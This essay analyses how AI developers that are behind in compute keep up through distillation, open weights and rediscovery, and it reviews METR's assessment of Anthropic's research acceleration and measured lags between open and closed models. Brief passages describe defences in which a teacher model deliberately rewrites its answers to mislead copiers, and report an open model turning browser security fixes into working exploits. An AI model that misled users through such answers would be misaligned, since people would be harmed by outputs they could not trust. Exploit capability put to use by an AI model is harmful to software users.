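A developer that lacks the chips to find the next innovation can still copy from a company that has found it. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies that far behind in compute could keep up. They are unlikely to invent better methods faster than the leaders, because experiments take compute and the leaders also employ excellent researchers. So they mostly have to reproduce the leaders' methods or train on the output of the leaders' models.

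### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one, it assigns a probability to every possible token. Distillation originally meant training a small model, the student, to match all these probabilities from a larger one, the teacher. The probabilities contain more information than the finished text because they also show which other tokens were nearly as likely.

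Companies that rent out access to their models don't reveal enough of this information for the original method to work, as Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Followers therefore use a simpler version. They collect questions of the kind the student should handle, have the teacher answer them, discard the bad answers and train the student to predict the rest token by token. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a model made by Alibaba. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes the project.

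Distillation saves compute because the student doesn't have to discover good answers by trial and error. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites figures from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen3, who used 1,800 chip-hours to bring a model to 74.4% on a mathematics competition by distillation, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them token by token. This corrects the student's actual mistakes, but it requires the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher must be one of the developer's own models or have open weights.

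### What a student learns well and badly

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also distilled R1 into several smaller models, using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The table shows their scores, as reported by Epoch AI, on two sets of competition math problems (AIME is the harder set) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

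| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 93.9% | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

A student model with 7 billion parameters is almost as good as R1 on the easier mathematics problems but far behind on the other two tests, so anyone who looked only at the first column would greatly overestimate how much it had learned.

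Other experiments have found that some abilities transfer much better than others. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) distilled a very small model to summarise text. The student closed 92% of the gap to its teacher on summary length, but only 12% on faithfulness to the source. Factual knowledge also transfers poorly. In *AgentArk* (2026), distillation improved scores on every set of questions, but least on medical ones, which depend more on remembered facts than on reasoning.

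Procedures can transfer well between models even without training. *D-Skill* (2026) turned records of a teacher model's work into written instructions, which a student model consulted while it worked. One student's score on spreadsheet tasks rose from 28.0 to 71.7, compared with 79.3 for the teacher. Across two sets of tasks and several pairs of models, the instructions closed 83% to 95% of the gap between student and teacher. Copying a known routine this way takes few resources, but success on such tasks is weak evidence that the method would work for open-ended research.

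Imitation works especially poorly for long projects. A student model trained only on the teacher's successes has no example to follow after a mistake the teacher would not have made, and one mistake tends to lead to another. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that imitation passes on the teacher's answers but not its ability to recover from errors. AI research depends heavily on that ability because most experiments fail, so the skill that matters most for automated research may be among the hardest to copy. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which the teacher gives feedback on the student's own attempts.

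Followers therefore still have to do their own reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that most of the compute for this goes into generating the student's attempts at problems, and that another model's attempts can't replace them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly provides a good starting point and that the large gains come afterwards. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without any teacher's reasoning, which showed that the distilled starting point is optional, though training without it was less efficient.

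The student also has to be capable enough to follow the teacher. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues gave students the first part of a correct solution and checked whether they could finish it. Students with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 92% for students with 4 billion. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that, past a certain point, a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), the best choice of teacher also depends on how much compute the student's developer has for training. A developer close to the frontier can therefore learn more from the leader's best model than a small company can.

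Even a capable student usually trails its teacher. It is often smaller, and the teacher's examples help it little with problems the teacher can't solve. It also starts late, because outsiders can't query the teacher before its release, and a new training run may then take another three months. But Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was once better than the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it so well from versions of Opus. A follower that filters the teacher's answers carefully and adds good training of its own could also overtake a particular teacher, though probably not the leader's next model.

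Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow set of skills. If it is fivefold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can train as if it had half the leader's compute, but only up to the level of models it can already query.

The benefit also shrinks as the follower catches up, because there is less left to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes this effect in its model of a pause in AI development, in which a follower secretly continues while the leader stops. Copying slows as the gap narrows, so the follower has to close the last part of the gap with its own research. With the model's parameter values, that research equals what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce.

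### The dispute over Chinese distillation

American complaints about distillation go back to at least 2024. That year, according to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of its terms. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million in just over six weeks. The White House had made a similar accusation in April, which the Chinese embassy called "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*.

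In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and considerably shortens development. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

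The agencies infer the importance of distillation partly from its scale, which Lambert considers a crude measure. He estimates that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. He dismisses DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, but on the same assumptions they would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, not far below the 4 billion that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. The content of the exchanges also matters, and some of DeepSeek's only graded answers or reworded politically sensitive ones.

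The agencies' account of DeepSeek also conflicts with the release dates of two models. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but they can't have contributed to the version of R1 that alarmed investors in January 2025.

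At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that the government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper, especially in manufacturing, but does not tell companies to distil American models. Scholars at Fudan University see the American campaign partly as a way to unite Congress and the executive behind a common agenda.

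Sources disagree mainly about how much difference distillation has made. The American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Zyphra researcher said American developers pay human experts to write out solutions, while Chinese developers get similar material more cheaply from American models. If Chinese developers lost access to those models, they could hire experts in China, which would be slower and more expensive but would not stop them.

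A company that can copy what works should need fewer experiments, so it should spend a larger share of its research compute on final training runs. Spending data allow a rough test of this. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. MiniMax fits the prediction, but much of the reason for its higher share is a single video model, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. The figures also end in 2025, before much of the alleged copying took place.

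These companies evidently do a lot of their own research, so the agencies probably exaggerate when they call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. But a several-fold saving is large for a developer short of chips, and the companies are unlikely to have made tens of millions of queries if they learned little from the answers.

### What open weights add

Distillation copies a model through its answers, while open weights give followers the model itself. They can train it further, combine it with their own data and use its output probabilities for on-policy distillation. They usually don't get the training data or code, so they can't repeat the original training. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once people have downloaded them.

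One expensive training run can therefore support many developers. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports that some people in the industry think Chinese developers keep up because DeepSeek releases a nearly frontier-level base model and the others improve it with further training. This is hearsay, but plausible. If it is true, many apparently separate developers may depend on one company's decision to publish.

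Open weights can also pass on what their developer distilled from other models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes a route from American models to Chinese developers, through alleged unauthorised copying, and then back to Western developers, who can lawfully learn from the Chinese open models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) likewise finds prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. Borrowing in both directions helps everyone involved, but it doesn't necessarily help the follower overtake the leader.

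An open model that can do AI research gives followers both a product and a way to make further progress. They could rent a closed model for research, but its owner can monitor them, forbid them to build competitors or cut them off. With open weights, a follower can specialise the model for research and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. Researchers are already training models for autonomous machine-learning engineering, as in *MLExpert* (2026).

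How much a follower gains from such a release depends on how many chips it has. Suppose eight H100s can run 40 AI researchers at once. A start-up that rents 800 H100s for a year at $2.50 an hour each pays about $17.5 million and can run 4,000 AI researchers. A company with as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could devote a tenth of it to the same model and run about 870,000, more than 200 times as many. Both would also need chips for experiments. The release would make the start-up's AI researchers as skilled as the large company's, but the start-up would still have far fewer of them.

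Companies and governments with many chips but only a mediocre model of their own would therefore benefit most. Small developers would gain research help they could not have built themselves, but Tse and colleagues note that even running and adapting the largest open models takes substantial compute and expertise. The leader may also have a better model by then, since Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best open models in 2026 at four months.

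### Why developers release weights, and what could make them stop

Publishing weights can be good business for a follower. It attracts users who would not pay for the second-best closed model, and it lets other companies supply the chips to serve them. It also puts pressure on the leader's prices and brings in outside improvements. When Meta was releasing the weights of its best models, Mark Zuckerberg argued that the wider AI community would make them better and that outside scrutiny would make them safer. Followers also imitate each other. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's R1 succeeded, and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

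States have their own reasons to support open models, which let a country keep its data at home and adapt AI to its own languages without depending on a foreign supplier. In 2026 the United States gave other governments a reason to worry about that dependence when it placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Uren says this effectively kept everyone from using the models until the government lifted the controls at the end of June. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that 64 signatories of a declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 had already endorsed open-source AI, although the United States and Britain did not sign.

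The commercial case for releasing open weights weakens as a developer approaches the frontier, because it has more to lose by giving its best model away. Since mid-2024, Alibaba has kept its best models closed while releasing most of the others. Meta also moved away from open release, and in early 2026 it reportedly planned to keep its next model closed at first and eventually offer open versions.

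If models could do AI research, developers would have another reason to stop publishing their weights. A company that published a model capable of doing its research would give the same capability to every competitor with enough chips to run it. Developers that had fallen behind might still publish theirs, since they would have less to lose and could hope to attract outside help in competing with the leader.

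Another reason to withhold a model's weights is that the developer can't repair or withdraw an open model that turns out to help people make weapons. Z.ai, which publishes open models itself, worked with Concordia AI, a safety organisation, to develop the framework by Tse and colleagues. The framework recommends more cautious limits for open models than for closed ones, because most safeguards that work for a hosted model disappear on release. If governments or developers acted on this, the supply of open models could end above a certain level of capability, even if less capable ones remained plentiful.

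### How leaders can limit copying

A leader has the most control over copying if it keeps its best model internal. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, and they may not know what it can do. The leader can still use it for research and to train the weaker models it sells. But it gives up revenue that could have paid for more chips, and it risks losing customers to a rival that releases sooner. Lambert thinks that companies could restrict very valuable models to their own products, but that no leading developer will soon stop selling direct access to its models.

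As a compromise, leaders can sell access to their models while revealing less. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already hide their models' full reasoning or show only summaries. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that student models still learned something from commercial models' summaries. It also tested defences that alter a teacher model's answers to make them less useful for training. Students that concentrated on the most instructive answers scored about 50% higher than those that treated all answers alike, so earlier tests had made the defences look better than they were.

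Such defences can also make the leader's own model slower or its answers worse. The fastest one that Allouah and colleagues tested made the teacher take about 1.6 times as long to answer, and a leading alternative took 2.9 times as long. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports better protection when a teacher reasons properly first and then rewrites its reasoning to mislead students. But Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting could seriously reduce the quality of the reasoning, which paying customers would notice. The American agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers, but this spares other customers only if the company identifies the copiers correctly. Uren doubts that any restriction short of an outright ban would stop the copying for long.

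Companies also guard their methods, as Anthropic did when it had METR redact evidence about its research gains. But researchers often take methods with them when they change employers. Some move from leading companies to smaller ones, for example from OpenAI to Mistral, while others move to the leaders, which can pay more. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Staff movement therefore spreads knowledge without clearly favouring followers.

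Theft is rarer than distillation but could be more damaging. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Stolen weights would give a follower all of the model's capabilities, whereas distillation loses some. Leaders that keep their best models internal therefore also have to secure the weights, because a single theft could undo months of secrecy. A thief would still need chips to run the model and would have to do its own research to improve it.

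### Whether automated research makes secrets easier to keep

Automated research would probably make leaks of methods rarer but larger. Labs would employ far fewer people who could leak methods or be hired by rivals, and AI systems don't change jobs or talk to friends at other companies. But each remaining human researcher might know much more than a typical one does today. The AI systems would also leave written records of their ideas and experiments, so one thief could take the whole research history.

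Secrecy does not prevent others from finding the same methods independently. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than any earlier program. Although DeepMind had released only a general description, a small academic team came fairly close within seven months, scoring 80.3% to AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. After OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months. In both cases, rivals knew that the goal was achievable and roughly where to look. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), each major advance since 2022 has followed the same pattern. One company jumps ahead, others work out what it did, and the gap closes faster than the time before.

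Followers' own AI systems could speed this up by trying many possible explanations for a leader's results. Evidence that they can do so is weak so far. The two models that Owen and Bye tested fell far short of matching a recent technique they had not seen. That test is similar to rediscovering a leader's technique, though a follower would have people to direct the search and more clues from the leader's model.

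Even if rediscovery does speed up, secrecy could become more valuable. Suppose a follower needs 12 months to rediscover a leader's method once it knows the method exists, and automation then makes everyone's research four times as fast. The table compares this with a case in which the leader hides the advance for six months. It gives the capability gap in months of progress at the leader's pace before automation.

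| Situation | Months hidden | Months to rediscover | Lag (months) | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation, nothing hidden | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Before automation, hidden at first | 6 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Both four times as fast, nothing hidden | 0 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Both four times as fast, hidden at first | 6 | 3 | 9 | 36 |
| Leader four times as fast, follower twice, hidden at first | 6 | 6 | 12 | 48 |

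If the follower learns of an advance immediately, faster rediscovery fully offsets the leader's faster progress. But if the leader keeps the advance secret for six months, automation doesn't shorten that delay, and the leader achieves much more during it. In this case, automation halves the lag from 18 months to 9 but doubles the capability gap from 18 to 36 months of progress at the pre-automation pace.

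Competition limits how long a leader can wait before releasing a model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic released Fable 5 about 114 days after it finished training Mythos, assuming training ended in mid-February 2026. They also find that OpenAI and Anthropic together have recently released a new model every 51 days on average, down from every 213 days in the period that ended in 2024. However, if the pace of progress has roughly doubled since then, a 114-day wait now gives the leader about the same advantage as a 228-day wait did before. A leader without a close rival could wait much longer, because few customers would have a better alternative.

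## What the measured gaps between developers show so far

When a leading developer delays releasing a model, outsiders have to wait longer to measure it. Most comparisons between developers use released models, so they give only a partial view, but by late 2026 there were enough comparisons for a rough test of the two predictions.

If research leads compound, the leader should speed up more than its rivals. Followers should take longer to reach each new level, and fewer developers should remain near the top. If the gains spread, followers should speed up soon after the leader does, so their lag should hold steady or shrink. The number of developers near the top should stay the same or grow.

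Some measurements can't help show which prediction is right. Under either prediction, the number of developers that have reached a fixed capability level should rise, and the capability gap can widen even if the time lag between developers stays the same.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on a leader's pace comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, staff numbers, the use of AI and test scores, including scores for unreleased models. However, Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to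 the models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale that combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9.

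The estimate depends partly on models the public has not seen. Adding the newest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise steady pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the increase in pace. If the old pace is 1 and the new one 1.9, AI assistance would contribute about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the company would have reached about 1.2 without it. METR also thinks that other factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. It thinks AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

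Even so, a doubled pace implies that AI helps researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Capability depends on training compute as well as methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, improving methods two to three times as fast through labour alone takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelvefold.

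The calculation is sensitive to how much experiments matter. If compute gets a two-thirds weight, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, the labour needed rises to between 8 and 27 times, before any allowance for harder ideas. But if the true figure is near ten, developers whose models are a few months older could be at a real disadvantage. The prediction of concentration rests on this disadvantage, which METR's assessment cannot test because it covers only one developer.

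### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Such information could help a rival even if it did not describe any methods. The rival could use an estimate of algorithmic progress to judge how much there was to find, and an account of bottlenecks to see where extra chips or staff would be wasted. If Anthropic is right about this, its competitors are close enough to act on such information, and its lead depends partly on keeping it from them.

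Anthropic may have had other reasons, however. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic alone decided what to remove, so outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material was commercially sensitive and how much was merely awkward. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

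An earlier report by the company illustrates how public and private accounts can differ. The public version, published in August, described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

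Publishing the missing evidence might not settle the size of the acceleration either. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them.

### Whether Anthropic is pulling ahead or catching up

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic has accelerated more than the industry and is pulling ahead, but METR offers two other explanations, both of which concern the scores rather than actual differences in developers' progress.

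Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 models may have been better than their scores showed. That would make the company's earlier progress look too slow and the later rise too steep, so 1.4 would be the better estimate. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Tuning would have raised the other developers' earlier scores, so including their models in the comparison would hide some of the recent improvement, and 1.9 would be the better estimate. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and either could be true without Anthropic's lead over its rivals having grown.

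A third interpretation, in which the figures are evidence for spread, comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024. The industry's best scores on the ECI began rising about twice as fast that year. Epoch AI dates the change to April and associates it with reasoning models and reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist argues that the acceleration was really at OpenAI, which overtook the others and held the frontier for a while. Anthropic's scores did not accelerate until late 2025, when they did so by a similar factor and the company caught up. On this account, two companies each doubled their pace once, more than a year apart, rather than the frontier doubling its pace twice. Anthropic's doubling may simply be the result of a later change to large-scale reinforcement learning.

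On this account, METR's 1.9 measures a follower adopting what a leader had already done. This fits METR's view that factors other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025, but fits less well with the guess that AI now causes 80% of the acceleration. That guess, however, rests on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see. Both explanations could be partly right if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI assistance has since kept it going. When research speeds up, new ideas become harder to find sooner, so research effort has to keep growing to sustain the pace. In 2027, a late change of method should leave Anthropic's progress steady at its new pace, while growing AI assistance should make it accelerate again, along with OpenAI's.

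### How far open models trail closed ones

Nobody has published an assessment like METR's for every leading developer. But outsiders can compare released models, and they most often compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones.

The most recent measurement, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses the Progress Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open model, Raschka counts the days between when a publicly available closed model first matched its score and when the open model's weights were released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. By 3 December those figures were 93 and 177 days. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index that day with 368 points, compared with 337 for Kimi and 323 for Ergo.

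Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how far open models lag behind the frontier on Epoch's general index and on several kinds of task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones.

| Source and kind of test | Open models | Lag |
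|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general index, at release | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka, general index, on 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, general index, on 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, general index, October 2025 estimate | Best at the time | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, since January 2026 | Best at the time | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
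| AISI, attack on a simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, reasoning about furniture assembly | Best at the time | About 7 months |

The estimates lie between two and seven months, but they differ on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's general average rose from three months to four. AISI's range for hacking fell from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months for the two newer ones. Raschka's figures for earlier models show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95.

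These figures also describe China's lag behind the United States fairly well, because China's best models have mostly been open. On 20 April 2026, Moonshot released the open model Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba's strongest model, released the same day, scores 150.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher than both five months earlier. American developers also release open models, but on Raschka's measure the best of these is about three months behind the best Chinese one. Comparisons of open models will become a less reliable measure of China's progress if its developers start keeping their best models closed.

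### Why the estimates differ

The estimates disagree partly because they measure the lag up to different dates. By Raschka's measure, Kimi was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind 29 days later, though the model had not changed. If the next leading open model arrives four months after Kimi and is also 64 days behind at release, the lag between the two releases will average about 124 days, nearly twice the lag at release. AISI measures from one model's release to another's, while Epoch AI's hacking estimate measures back from October 2026, which gives longer lags for the same models.

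A similar problem arises when converting between the lag in months and the gap in points. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at 8 points, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, yet the best open models' average lag was four months. The two averages need not match because progress comes in jumps, but anyone who hears only "four months" may underestimate the gap.

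The choice of test affects the measured gap at least as much. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks that each test one skill. The simulated network requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on the network as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either a hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. The result still fits the finding that imitation works worst on long projects.

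A follower can also seem to be catching up because the leader's models are already near a test's maximum score. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues studied public models and also concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

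Developers can also train on material that resembles the tests, which raises scores more than it raises general ability. When Epoch AI tried to automate its own work, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports, with about as much background as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and fell short on open-ended ones. The open models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. This suggests that benchmark scores make open models look closer to the frontier than they are in ordinary work, though 11 tasks are too few to estimate the gap in months.

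Some of AISI's testing choices make open models look worse. AISI did not optimise its setup for them, so it thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities. It also gave every model the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of money. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which would help on tasks where a single success is enough.

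Finally, open models may need longer to match some advances than others. AISI warned that its results did not predict how soon open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. By October, GLM-5.3 had come close, scoring 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. But Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171 by then.

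### How many developers are at the frontier

On 23 October 2026, three developers had models within three points of the top score on Epoch AI's general index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Google's early September model had scored 157, so a count taken a few weeks earlier would have left Google out.

Earlier counts were just as unstable. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI was largely alone at the top after releasing its first reasoning models in 2024. By February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) was level with OpenAI's o3-mini (141.6). The table covers the period from then on. The counts are minimums, because Epoch AI has not scored every model.

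| Date | Highest score | Developers within 3 points | Developers within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | 147.4 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 2 | 4 |
| 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 23 October 2026 | 169 | 3 | 3 |

In early August 2025, xAI, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Anthropic were all within three points of one another. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, and only xAI remained within three points of the top. Google, Alibaba and Anthropic dropped out of the count even though their own scores had not changed. Uncertainty about the scores makes the count even less reliable, since the confidence interval for a single model is typically eight to ten points wide, much wider than either margin in the table.

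The number of frontier developers has therefore moved between about one and five since 2024 without a clear trend. It has neither settled at one, as strong concentration would imply, nor grown to dozens. Some of the developers in the group have also changed. Alibaba was near the top in August 2025 but about nine points behind in April 2026, when Meta was within five points.

Counting the developers that have reached a fixed score gives a much clearer result. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. By 20 April 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba had also reached that score, and Z.ai had missed it by less than a tenth of a point. So at least six developers had a model at a level that was the frontier less than nine months earlier. An open model that lags by half a year can also still have dangerous abilities. In tests by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser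 into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

### Models that the public has not seen

Apart from those in METR's assessment, all these counts and lags leave out unreleased models. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models, and Tech Jack Solutions makes the same point about Epoch AI's four-month figure.

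The error can be large. The April 2026 count excluded Anthropic, which may have had the most capable model, because its best generally available model, Claude Opus 4.7, was 3.2 points behind OpenAI's best, just outside the three-point margin. Anthropic had already finished training Mythos, and an early version of it beat GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's hacking index.

Followers keep models private for a while too, so the correction depends on the difference between the two delays:

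true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If the leader holds its model back for 114 days, the estimate for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, and the follower releases after 30, a public lag of 64 days corresponds to a true lag of 148 days. These delays are only illustrative for Kimi, since nobody outside Moonshot knows how long it waited.

Changes in how long a leader holds models back before release can also make the gap appear to grow or shrink when it hasn't. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for 218 days. A leader that cut that delay to 114 days would add 104 days to every follower's public lag without extending its actual lead. A change of that size could more than account for the increase in Epoch AI's average lag from three months to four.

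The unreleased models missing from these comparisons matter most for automated research, because developers use their newest internal models to do it. A follower's position therefore depends on how its internal models compare with the leader's, which nobody outside the companies can measure. METR has seen Anthropic's internal scores, but no published assessment compares them with the scores of OpenAI's and Google's unreleased models on the same tests.

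### From a steady lag to a capability gap

The capability gap can grow even while the lag shrinks, if the leader accelerates enough. The next table applies METR's two estimates of the acceleration to the measured lags, using the midpoints of AISI's ranges. Each gap is in months of progress at the leader's old pace.

| Lag before and after | Gap before | Gap after, pace 1.4 times | Gap after, pace 1.9 times |
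|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 4 months | 4 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| From 3 to 4 months (Epoch AI, general) | 3 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
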